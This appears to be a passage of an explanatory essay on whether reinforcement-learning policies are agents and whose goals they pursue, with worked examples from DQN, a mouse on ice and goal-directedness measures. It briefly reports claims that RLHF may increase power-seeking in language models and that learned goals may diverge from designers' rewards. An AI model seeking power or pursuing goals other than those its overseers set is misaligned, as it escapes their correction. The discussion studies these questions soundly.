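# Whether reinforcement-learning policies are agents, and whose goals they pursue

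## What reinforcement learning trains and what might be called the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. A learning rule then adjusts the program so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play chess and Go and to control robot hands, and companies use it to adjust the large language models behind chatbots.

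Reinforcement-learning researchers call the thing that learns and acts an "agent". In everyday use, and in much of philosophy, an agent is someone who does things for reasons and has aims. The technical term implies neither, and its meaning varies by author. It can mean the finished program, the program together with the machinery that runs it, the rule that trained it, or the whole project of training. This ambiguity matters in practice. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that artificial agents that competently pursue goals might be dangerous, because goal-directed behaviour can go badly wrong outside the conditions the designers had in mind. To tell whether a particular system poses that danger, we need to know which part of it, if any, has a goal, and whose goal it is.

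### Observation, action, reward

In the standard picture, an agent and an environment interact in a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation and outputs an action. The environment changes in response and produces a new observation and a reward. For example, when a program moves a marker through a maze, the observation is the marker's square, the actions are the four directions, and the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise.

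The policy is the mapping from what the system observes to what it does. It can be a lookup table with one row per square, or a neural network with billions of parameters, and it often gives probabilities instead of a single action: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. (In the maze the state is just the observation. Where a single observation leaves out something important, the state has to summarise earlier ones too.)

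What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over time. From step $t$ onward it is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, works through a case with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the end. Getting there in 15 steps is worth 0.86, and getting there in 17 is worth 0.84, so the discount favours the shorter route. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward would count.

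A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state. Reward and value can easily differ. Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses the example of making coffee. Drinking the cup is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to the cup.

Model-free methods learn a policy, a value function or both directly from experience. Q-learning, for instance, learns a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, which is the return to expect from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. The program then takes the action with the largest number. Model-based methods also use a model, a function that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and a possible action. According to Murphy, the program can use such a model to compute a policy, or it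 can search ahead through the model. A policy computed by planning during training may run afterwards with no model or lookahead, whereas a program that uses decision-time search computes the consequences of possible actions before taking one. Calling a method "model-based" therefore does not establish which of the two the finished system does.

Haas notes that psychologists and neuroscientists often associate model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed decision-making, as when a chess player thinks several moves ahead. On that reading, much of reinforcement learning trains habits.

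### What reward does to a policy

The role of reward is easiest to see in REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that many later methods build on. A policy with parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, the connection weights) runs through one episode, say one trip through the maze, and the algorithm then makes this change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

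The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken, $a_t$, more probable in that state. The algorithm moves them in that direction by an amount proportional to $G_t$, the return that followed. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size, and $\gamma^t$ gives less weight to later time steps. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the update "increases the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns" and lowers it for actions that lead to low ones.

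Suppose the maze begins with a fork, and a single parameter $\theta$ controls the choice there, with the probability of going right equal to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two directions are equally likely. The program happens to go right and reaches the exit with a return of 0.86. The gradient term is 0.5, so with a learning rate of 1 the parameter rises to 0.43 and the probability of going right rises to about 0.61. If the program had gone left and never found the exit, the return would have been 0 and the parameter would not have changed. In practice researchers usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the value function's estimate for that state, so the update depends on whether the return was better or worse than expected. With a baseline of 0.5, the failed trip to the left would have raised the probability of going right to about 0.56.

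In this calculation, the reward multiplies a change to the parameters. It is not an input to $\pi$, which takes a square of the maze and returns probabilities. A designer may add past rewards to the observation, but the method does not require it. After the update, the program at the fork goes right more often because its parameter is now 0.43, and it would do so just as often if someone deleted the reward function.

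A large network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that strengthens a behaviour after one episode also changes what the network does in situations that did not come up in that episode.

### Training a policy and running it

Murphy separates three processes that happen at once during training. The environment's state changes, the system's internal state changes as observations come in, and the policy's parameters change, typically more slowly. The third process usually stops when training ends, leaving a frozen policy. People mostly deal with this frozen policy when they play against a game program or type a question to a chatbot.

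Many frozen policies have a memory, so they can react differently to the same observation at different times. A recurrent network, for example, carries a summary of past observations from step to step, so different histories can lead to different actions in the same spot. Its parameters still stay fixed, and if the maze's exit moved overnight, no learning rule would change them.

### Four candidates

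With these pieces in place, there are at least four things that "the agent" might be.

| Candidate | What it consists of | Where reward comes in | Once training has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | The mapping from observations to actions | Nowhere, unless the designers put it among the observations | Stays fixed |
| The running system | The policy in operation: the network, any search, the rule that picks an action, any memory, and the connection to a game or a machine | As for the policy, though a search may add up predicted rewards | Parameters stay fixed; memory and search results change at every step |
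| The learning algorithm | The rule that changes the policy in response to experience and reward | As an input | Stops operating |
| The training process | The learning algorithm, the environment, the reward function, any outer selection loop, and the people who adjust them | People define it and the environment delivers it | Ends, unless people start again with a new design |

Standard texts switch between these without comment. Within a couple of pages, Murphy describes an agent that passes its internal state to its policy to get an action, which fits the running system, and an agent whose goal is to choose a policy that maximises expected reward, which fits the learning algorithm. An older survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the learner as the agent: "The agent's job is to find a policy". Haas describes the agent as "the learner or decision-maker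 in question". The difference between the two may not matter during training, but it does afterwards, because the system keeps making decisions after it stops learning.

Murphy describes the source of the reward in two ways. In the first diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal, but in the formal definition a few pages later, the environment sends them. The equations work either way, so an engineer can accept both descriptions, but the difference is central to the question of whose goal a system pursues. For artificial systems, Haas says directly that the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the researcher wants the system to achieve.

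Part of the explanation may be that the field has put its effort elsewhere. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that researchers model environments carefully and agents hardly at all. Their second complaint, that the field treats learning as finding the solution to a task and not as adaptation, bears directly on the table. If learning means finding a solution, the natural thing to single out is that solution, a frozen policy. If learning means adapting, a system that has stopped learning has lost what made it interesting. The third dogma they list is the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

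The formalism doesn't determine which candidate is the agent either, because it fits more than one. Murphy shows that stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary procedure for adjusting a network's weights, can itself be described as a sequential decision problem. The state is the current set of weights, each action is a point at which to evaluate the function being optimized, and the "policy" is the rule that sets the size of the next step, which people usually pick by hand. The vocabulary of states, actions and policies therefore applies to the learning algorithm as well as to what it trains, so being able to describe a component as an agent interacting with an environment is very weak evidence that the component has aims.

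### Turner's case for saying "policy"

In 2023 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, urged people in AI safety to call trained systems policies instead of agents. Safety researchers are trying to find out whether a trained network plans, has goals or is aware of its situation, and Turner argues that calling it an agent assumes the answer. He compares this to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". The term "policy" is standard and accurate, and it is neutral because it describes what the network does without implying how it does it.

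Turner calls some policies agentic. His example is a policy that computes its actions by searching three steps ahead for the outcome with the most diamonds, where the network itself represents the number of diamonds it predicts. But someone has to find such a computation in a policy before calling it agentic, and the name of the training method is not evidence of one. The word "agent" is not evidence either. Researchers were already using it for policies by 1995, well before anyone trained large neural networks by reinforcement learning, and they did not choose it by studying which training methods tend to produce planning.

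The word could still have turned out to be apt, and Turner reviews five pieces of evidence that reinforcement learning produces agentic cognition.

1. People use these methods for video games and robots, tasks that look autonomous and directed at action. Turner counts this as weak evidence.
2. Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that no human could demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. But if people could demonstrate it they could train on the demonstrations, so the advantage seems to be only that a training signal is available in more situations.
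3. Many of the algorithms are on-policy, which means that the policy's current behaviour determines the data it learns from next. That might favour policies whose actions set up their own later actions. Turner calls the thought vague.
4. Some experiments with language models appear to show that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward, increases tendencies such as power-seeking. Turner had only skimmed the work, and allowed that it might turn out to be persuasive.
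5. Humans and other animals seem to learn by something like reinforcement learning, and humans are sometimes agentic.

Scientific evidence supports the first half of the fifth. Haas recounts work from the mid-1990s showing that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that corrects each prediction of future reward using the prediction made a moment later. The second half is weaker, because brains differ from artificial networks in many ways besides the learning rule, and people's ability to plan might come from any of them.

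Turner does not conclude from this that reinforcement learning is harmless. He leans towards thinking that it can connect abilities a network already has to the pursuit of goals. But he denies that this follows from the algorithm's name, and he adds that a network trained only to predict text could also seek power. People still make the assumption he objects to. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada presents reinforcement-learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems and asks whether such agents can deserve blame.

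### Replies to Turner

Some readers agreed that the word "agent" has misleading associations but wanted to keep it. They thought it was normal to explain that a reinforcement-learning agent need not plan ahead and may be closer to a bundle of situation-dependent reactions, and that correcting the associations is easier than renaming a field's central term. Turner answered that no coordinated renaming was necessary, because anyone can switch to "policy" on their own and still be understood. The two sides disagree here about whether keeping "agent" or switching to "policy" does less damage, not about any fact concerning trained networks.

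A more technical objection is that "agent" and "policy" are not always interchangeable. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents may all run the same policy, so replacing "agent" with "policy" throughout would count five players as one. AlphaZero, the board-game program, raises another difficulty because it runs a tree search between receiving the board position and choosing a move. The whole process can be called its policy, since a policy is a mapping however the system computes it, even if the computation includes an extensive search. But AlphaZero's developers use "policy" more narrowly, for the output of a network that suggests moves to the search. Calling that component the "policy network" removes the ambiguity.

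The point about five players leads to the most fundamental reply, which is that a policy is a mathematical function, and a function cannot be an agent. At most, its execution can be. An AI's source code does nothing until a computer runs it, and a policy network does nothing until somebody samples from it repeatedly and connects the results to a game, a simulator or a motor. On this account, calling the policy an agent is a category mistake, which is worse than a loaded choice of words, and the thing to examine is the running system. Somebody objected that a sleeping agent would then stop being an agent. The answer was that a sleeping person, unlike a file on a disk, still has processes running and can wake up. I think the distinction holds, but, as its proponent agreed, it only shows where to look for agency and gives no reason to expect any there.

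Another argument favours the learner as the agent. Suppose an agent is a system that learns about its environment, uses what it has learned to form plans towards a goal, and carries those plans out. The learning algorithm together with its training then fits the definition better than the policy it produces, because it learns from the environment, forms the policy as its plan, and carries out the plan by running the policy. The frozen policy would qualify only if it could itself learn about a new environment while running. The argument works best for model-based methods, because a model-free learner may never form anything that could be called a model.

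Only one reply offers a mechanism by which reinforcement learning might produce goals where other training does not, and it depends on sparse reward. When a language model is trained in the ordinary way to predict the next word, the training signal grades each prediction separately. In reinforcement learning, reward is often zero at nearly every step, and a long series of actions may earn a single number at the end. The signal therefore gives little information about how to reach the reward, which leaves the training procedure far more room. To get any reward, the policy has to take steps that are rewarded only later, and an internal representation of a goal would help organise them. Such a representation is less obviously useful in predictive training, and whenever it makes a prediction worse, the next update tends to weaken it.

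The argument is plausible, and its author agreed with Turner that the updates themselves contain no special ingredient of agency. But it is an argument about likelihoods, without experimental support. It also strictly concerns sparse feedback. Designers often add intermediate rewards to make learning easier, and the more they add, the smaller the contrast, though the signal will usually still be coarser than a grade for every word.

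Two further replies weaken the link between reinforcement learning and agency by suggesting that agency may arise without it. The first is that language models learn to imitate text by people, who plan, scheme and pursue goals, so a model may pick up agentic behaviour before any reinforcement learning begins. The second concerns direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to people's choices between pairs of answers. It aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but most researchers do not count it as reinforcement learning. If both methods shape a model in the same way, calling one of them reinforcement learning explains little. One could answer that repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, with fresh answers from the model each time, amount to reinforcement learning under another name, but that answer lends some support to Turner's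 suspicion of the names.

### Four standards for agency

Several of these exchanges depend on what counts as an agent. Four standards are especially useful for comparing cases, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To apply this definition, one alters what the actions lead to and checks whether the policy changes too.

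Butlin (2022) takes the instrumental view. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* defends the field's habit of calling reinforcement-learning systems agents, on the ground that their learning is sensitive to the consequences of their outputs. Supervised-learning systems, which are given the correct output for each example, learn only to produce better outputs for individual inputs, so Butlin does not count them as agents.

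Under Turner's internal-planning criterion, a policy counts as "agentic" only if someone has found that it plans towards a goal it represents internally. The evidence has to come from how the policy computes its actions; good performance or training on reward is not enough.

The intentional stance, by contrast, disregards how a system works inside. In *Precis of the intentional stance*, Dennett (1988) describes it as a strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. He counts any system that one can predict and explain this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

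## A game player whose learning has been switched off

DQN, short for "deep Q-network", is a program that learned to play Atari video games. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2015, and it played many of the games about as well as people do. It takes the pixels on the screen as input and outputs the moves open to a human player, such as pushing the joystick left. Its reward comes from the game's score. The researchers trained it on each game separately, and it lost the ability to play one game when they trained it on another.

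Once a DQN plays well enough, the engineers can switch off its learning and let it keep playing. The frozen DQN does no search, has no model of the game and receives only the last few frames as input. It computes one number for each possible move and makes the move with the largest number. The score is usually on the screen, so the network still receives it as pixels, but the program no longer uses it as a reward.

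By the instrumental view this player is an agent, and by the causal definition it generally isn't.

### How credit passes back through a game

The numbers that DQN computes are estimates of $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after making move $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning corrects them after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the move led to and $\alpha$ is the step size. The part in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best move now available. A table can hold all the estimates for a small game, but Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so DQN computes the estimates with a neural network and adjusts the network's weights to shrink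 the error.

Suppose a game opens with a choice between a coin and a key. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key earns nothing but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. All value estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

In the first game, the program happens to take the key. The reward is 0 and the estimate for opening the chest is still 0, so nothing changes. Then it opens the chest. The error is 10, and the estimate for that move rises to 5. In the second game it takes the key again. The reward is still 0, but the estimate for the best move in the next room is now 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. With more games the estimate for the key approaches 9, while the estimate for the coin can never rise above 1.

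After two games, the program prefers the key, although taking it has never earned a point. In a longer game, credit would keep passing back, one move further each time.

### Agency as a matter of history

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. Dretske uses learning as an example of how thought comes to govern behaviour, and he sets three conditions. First, an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment, as when a bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Second, the system learns to produce a certain output in that state, as when the bird learns to peck. Third, the correlation helps to explain why the system learns this, so the bird must learn to peck partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

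Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or a designer could also make it. One answer is that without the learning requirement, too many things would count as agents. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, must have some internal state that tracks the season and triggers the change, but few people would call it an agent. Butlin admits that this answer doesn't fully justify the requirement, but grants Dretske the requirement anyway.

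His own complaint is that the conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigns pictures to 1,000 categories. In training, it gives each category a probability for a picture, then adjusts its weights using the correct label. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the weights that connect this pattern to the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but a heart also does that without being an agent.

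DQN's moves affect what appears on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. AlexNet also learns from labels that give the right answer, while a change in DQN's score doesn't show which move would have been best. To do well, DQN has to learn to reach states from which it can score. Butlin therefore requires a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that the process must be influenced by information about which inputs follow which outputs, and must work towards more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Q-learning meets both conditions, as the example of the key and the chest shows.

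The sensitivity can be crude. Monte Carlo control also counts. In this method, the program plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each move and averages the totals. Where a move led affects the total, even though the program never uses a record of it. Programs that search ahead through a learned model count too. A robot with a hand-written program for crossing one particular maze does not count. Although its moves are useful, it learned none of them.

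Butlin prefers to define agents as systems that perform actions, where an output is an action if the system produces it because of a learning process of the right kind. By this definition, DQN is still an agent after the engineers freeze it, since it still takes the key because of what the key led to during training. An untrained network with random weights is not yet an agent, but it gradually becomes one as learning explains more of what it does. Butlin also sees some attraction in defining agents as systems with the capacity to learn in this way, which would mean that DQN stopped being an agent as soon as it was frozen.

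Someone might object that an action's causes should lie closer to it, in reasoning at the moment of choice. Butlin replies that such an account would have trouble telling DQN from AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. That reply will persuade only people who already think the two differ. They may well not differ by Turner's internal-planning criterion, under which the frozen DQN is no more agentic than AlexNet until someone finds planning inside it.

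On the historical view, the frozen DQN has a definite goal, a high score, even with the scoring disconnected. In biology, a common theory holds that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Butlin extends this to learning. A set of weights that training preserved has the function of producing whatever effect led training to preserve it. When the learning is also sensitive to instrumental value, the system as a whole has the goal of greater reward over an episode.

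This is a thin sense of "goal". Butlin says that it doesn't describe what a person has in mind when acting, or what separates an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. Having a goal in this sense doesn't imply that the network represents the score, or that the player would pursue the score if the game changed.

### A copy that makes the same moves

Anyone who knows the optimal policy for a game can train a network to follow it by supervised learning, with screens as the inputs and the right moves as the labels. They can also copy a policy that isn't optimal, such as DQN's, by recording its moves on many screens and training a network to make the same moves. If the training succeeds, no one watching the game could tell the copy from DQN.

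Butlin concludes that the copy isn't an agent, though others conclude instead that reinforcement learning can't be necessary for agency. He concedes that neither Dretske's conditions nor instrumental usefulness can distinguish the two players on its own. The copy learned to respond selectively to screens, and its moves are useful for scoring because they are DQN's moves. But usefulness for scoring played no part in how the copy learned. Its training would have run the same way if the labels had come from a bad player, or from no player at all.

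On this view, their different training subjects the two players to different standards, even when they make the same move. Suppose DQN always steers into a particular obstacle. This is a failure for DQN, because training preserved its moves for their contribution to the score. If the copy also steers into the obstacle, it has done what its training preserved it for, which was to match DQN.

The distinction between a network trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate it is useless for predicting behaviour. If the original is dangerous, so is the imitator. Suppose an engineer copies DQN's file of weights to another computer. The copied network is presumably still an agent, since reinforcement learning still explains why its weights are what they are. But reinforcement learning also indirectly explains the imitator's weights, and copying a file is no more sensitive to instrumental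 value than supervised learning is. Butlin answers that instrumental relationships matter in the imitator only through the origin of its training data. It is hard to say whether that is a deep difference or just a less direct link to reinforcement learning.

The most extreme case is a system that arises by chance. Philosophers imagine a "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by accident in a swamp. He has no history of learning, so on the historical view he isn't an agent, at least to begin with, though he would talk, make plans and keep appointments. Butlin accepts this verdict. The equivalent game player would be a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match DQN's. Denying that this network is an agent seems fairly harmless. Denying that the swampman is one is much harder to accept, because he could explain what he was doing and why, and would change his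 plans on hearing that they would fail.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues treat changing one's plans when they would fail as the mark of an agent. They build on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, and contrast agents with things that are useful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if its customers cared more about price and the firm knew this.

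Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability $p = 0.75$ the mouse moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand square otherwise, and the mouse can't see which. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

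$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Choosing left succeeds only 30% of the time. Changing the ice, the cheese or both gives four versions of the problem.

| Chance of moving as chosen ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Success choosing right | Success choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
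| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

Suppose a mouse, or a program in its place, learns the original version until it reliably chooses right. We then move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$. A frozen policy keeps choosing right and now succeeds 30% of the time, however long it runs.

A learner does better. Suppose it estimates the success rate of each choice, starting at the old rates of 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left, and each attempt moves that choice's estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome, counting 1 for cheese and 0 for none. On average, after $n$ attempts at each choice, the estimate is $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9^n$ for right and $0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.9^n$ for left. Right is still ahead after six attempts at each, by 0.513 to 0.487, but left leads after seven, by 0.509 to 0.491. A particular run could switch sooner or later, because each actual outcome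 is either 1 or 0 rather than the average.

The calculation assumes that the learner tries both choices. If it always takes the one with the higher estimate, it won't find out that left has improved unless a run of bad luck pushes its estimate for right below its old estimate for left. On average, the estimate for right falls only towards 0.3, which is the same as the old estimate for left. Adapting therefore takes exploration as well as a learning rule. The proofs in Kenton and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that an agent always finds the best policy for the changed world.

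The same kind of experiment can reveal the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. Changing the ice then makes no difference to the mouse's policy, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. This model includes nothing beyond the cheese, so the cheese counts as the goal. A larger model might give a different result. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer. If the model includes whether the thermometer reads correctly, a correct reading is the goal, but if the model stops at the finished thermometer, the thermometer itself is the goal. Similarly, if a model of DQN stops at the score, the score is the goal. If it also includes what DeepMind wanted from high scores, the score may be a means.

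### Frozen players and thermostats

The definition applies to DQN as it does to the mouse. If someone rewired the joystick so that pushing it left moved the player's paddle right, the frozen DQN would still push left when the ball was on the left, and it would lose. With learning switched on, it would eventually learn the new controls. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training system as an agent but say that the learned policy, "in general", is not one. The qualification allows for policies that adapt while their weights stay fixed, as some robot controllers do.

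Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat in the same way. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about such a heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

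Still, a thermostat combined with its designers is a strange thing to call an agent. By the same reasoning, a spinal reflex is an agent once we include the evolution that shaped it. The thermostat's designers do all the adapting, and they would pass the test without the thermostat, which adds only a record of what they decided. DQN's training system is different because its learning algorithm would adapt to the new joystick without anyone redesigning it. Including the creation process makes more sense when that process contains something that adapts by itself. On the historical view, the thermostat fails simply because it never learned anything.

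Other writers treat agency as a matter of degree. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes carrying out a policy from generating one and sets out a continuum from fixed procedures to parameterised policies, then planners, then systems that devise new courses of action as they run. A thermostat would sit at the bottom and the frozen DQN one step up, which fits the intuition that DQN is more than a thermostat but less than a planner. The continuum leaves open where on the scale we should start to worry about goals.

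*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) still sets a threshold for agency but doesn't require adaptation. A system must have a choice, its actions must affect what happens next, and it must differ in predictability from passive physics. By this definition, reinforcement-learning systems have agency but lack intelligence, which does require adaptation. Having a choice means that some uncertainty about the action remains once the state is known. A DQN that always makes the move with the highest value leaves no such uncertainty, so on a strict reading it isn't an agent. The same network would meet this condition if it pressed a random button one time in twenty, though it is hard to see why so little randomness should determine whether it is an agent.

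### When the learner plays only one step

The historical view has been the less strict of the two so far, since the frozen player counts as an agent under it, but it is the stricter one for very simple learners.

The mouse on the ice makes one choice, gets the cheese or doesn't, and starts again in the middle. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of reward, and its choices don't affect the situation it faces next. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents. They learn which option is most likely to be rewarded, but they can't gain anything by steering towards better situations, because the situation never changes.

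Kenton and colleagues use a bandit learner to show where their formal models come from. They draw two rounds of play, in which the second round's policy depends on the choice and reward in the first, and then merge the rounds into one diagram. Their procedure identifies an agent in the merged diagram, as they expect. The learner that switched to left after about seven attempts at each choice is therefore an agent by the causal definition, though probably not by the instrumental view. The frozen DQN is probably an agent by the instrumental view but isn't one by the causal definition.

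Both views have a drawback here. The program that learned about the key and the chest could use the same update rule to learn about the mouse's cheese. In the mouse's world, the term $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ would always be zero, because no state follows. It seems to follow from the instrumental view that the same program becomes an agent in the key-and-chest game but not in the mouse's world. A defender could accept this, since the view ties agency to what a system has learned from, but "agent" would then describe a program and its past surroundings together.

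The causal definition has the opposite problem, because it counts as agents some learners that hardly seem to act. If all the pandas in AlexNet's training set were relabelled as bears and training continued, its outputs would change to match the new labels. AlexNet in training therefore looks like an agent, if being marked correct is the outcome that its outputs influence. Kenton and colleagues count the "critic" in some learning systems as an agent in its own right, though it only predicts reward, so they would have little reason to exclude the classifier.

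### A frozen policy that can see the cheese

The frozen mouse did badly partly because it could not see where the cheese was. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse on a floor without ice that sees the cheese, which is on the left or the right with equal probability, and goes towards it. This mouse's rule can be completely fixed, and it will still change direction when the cheese changes sides.

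Whether this counts as adapting depends on the description. If one treats the position of the cheese as an ordinary event, the mouse's policy is "go to the cheese", which never changes, so there is no agent. If one treats the position as part of how the world works, the policy is the direction the mouse takes, which changes with the world, so there is an agent. According to MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal definition, these are essentially the same causal model, yet the procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives opposite results for them. They blame the distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanisms", which the procedure needs but nobody has defined.

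Considering repeated play partly solves this problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a change to a mechanism lasts over many episodes, so that a learner can adapt to it from experience. On ice with $p = 0.75$, a mouse that sees the cheese and heads for it succeeds 75% of the time. If $p$ changes to 0.25, the same rule succeeds 25% of the time, while heading away from the cheese would succeed 75% of the time. A mouse whose learning has been switched off still heads for the cheese, but one that could learn would come to head away from it. Changing the ice therefore distinguishes following a visible target from adapting to the effects of one's actions, which moving the cheese did not do.

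Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that no repair can remove the dependence on description. They argue that one has to choose what counts as a change in behaviour before asking whether a system adapts. A fixed policy adapts whenever its input changes if any change of output counts, but it never adapts if only a change in the function from inputs to outputs counts. They make parallel arguments about a system's boundary with its surroundings, the causes of its actions, and its goals. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal.

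This explains the quarrel over frozen policies well, but the examples don't establish that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Someone who wants to know what DQN will do with a rewired joystick has already decided which changes matter, and the answer is then a fact about DQN. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive usefulness as one possible principle.

MacDermott and colleagues use predictive usefulness to measure goal-directedness by degrees. They ask how much better one can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a given goal, more or less competently, than by guessing at random. For a policy $\pi$ with a single decision $D$ between two options, the measure is

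$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \hat\pi(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

where $\hat\pi$ ranges over policies that reach some level of success at the goal and are otherwise as random as possible. Suppose the mouse that sees the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is then 80%, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse scores 0.19. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese score 0? No, it scores 0.69 as well, because the measure registers how systematically behaviour depends on a goal and ignores the direction.

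A frozen policy can score high on this measure, whatever its history and whether or not it could learn again. This fits the intentional stance, from which the measure derives. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure doesn't settle what the goal is. Is a mouse after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger? Would it want the cheese if it could only eat it later? They conclude that such a measure captures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. Similar questions arise for DQN, whose moves in an unchanged game might fit "raise the score" and "clear the screen" equally well.

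An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the goal that best fits a policy can differ greatly from the designers' reward. They took a small grid with a cliff along its top row and a rewarded square in the far corner, and computed optimal policies as they enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four. Measured against the actual reward, goal-directedness fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. They also used a neural network to find the goal that best predicted the policy, and goal-directedness measured against that goal stayed about level, at 34.3 and 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so the goal of reaching those squares described it better than the reward did.

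Both descriptions fit because the nearest squares were always rewarded. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure covers only the conditions in which the policy was observed, and that a goal that predicts behaviour there may not predict it elsewhere. Finding out which goal a frozen policy follows would require removing the reward from the nearest squares and watching where the policy goes.

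## An actor and a critic as one agent or two

DQN uses the same numbers to estimate returns and to pick its moves. Many other reinforcement-learning programs divide this work between an actor, which holds the policy and chooses actions, and a critic, which learns from the rewards to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. Kenton and colleagues analyse the smallest version of such a program, in which the actor makes one choice, the world moves to a new state, a reward follows, and the problem starts again.

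The mouse on the ice faced a problem of this form. Choosing right succeeded 70% of the time and choosing left 30%, so a well-trained critic would have the estimates $Q(\text{right}) = 0.7$ and $Q(\text{left}) = 0.3$. If $A$ is the actor's choice, $S$ the square where the mouse ends up and $R$ the reward (1 for cheese, 0 for none), the actor's objective $Y$ and the critic's objective $W$ are

$$Y = Q(A) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

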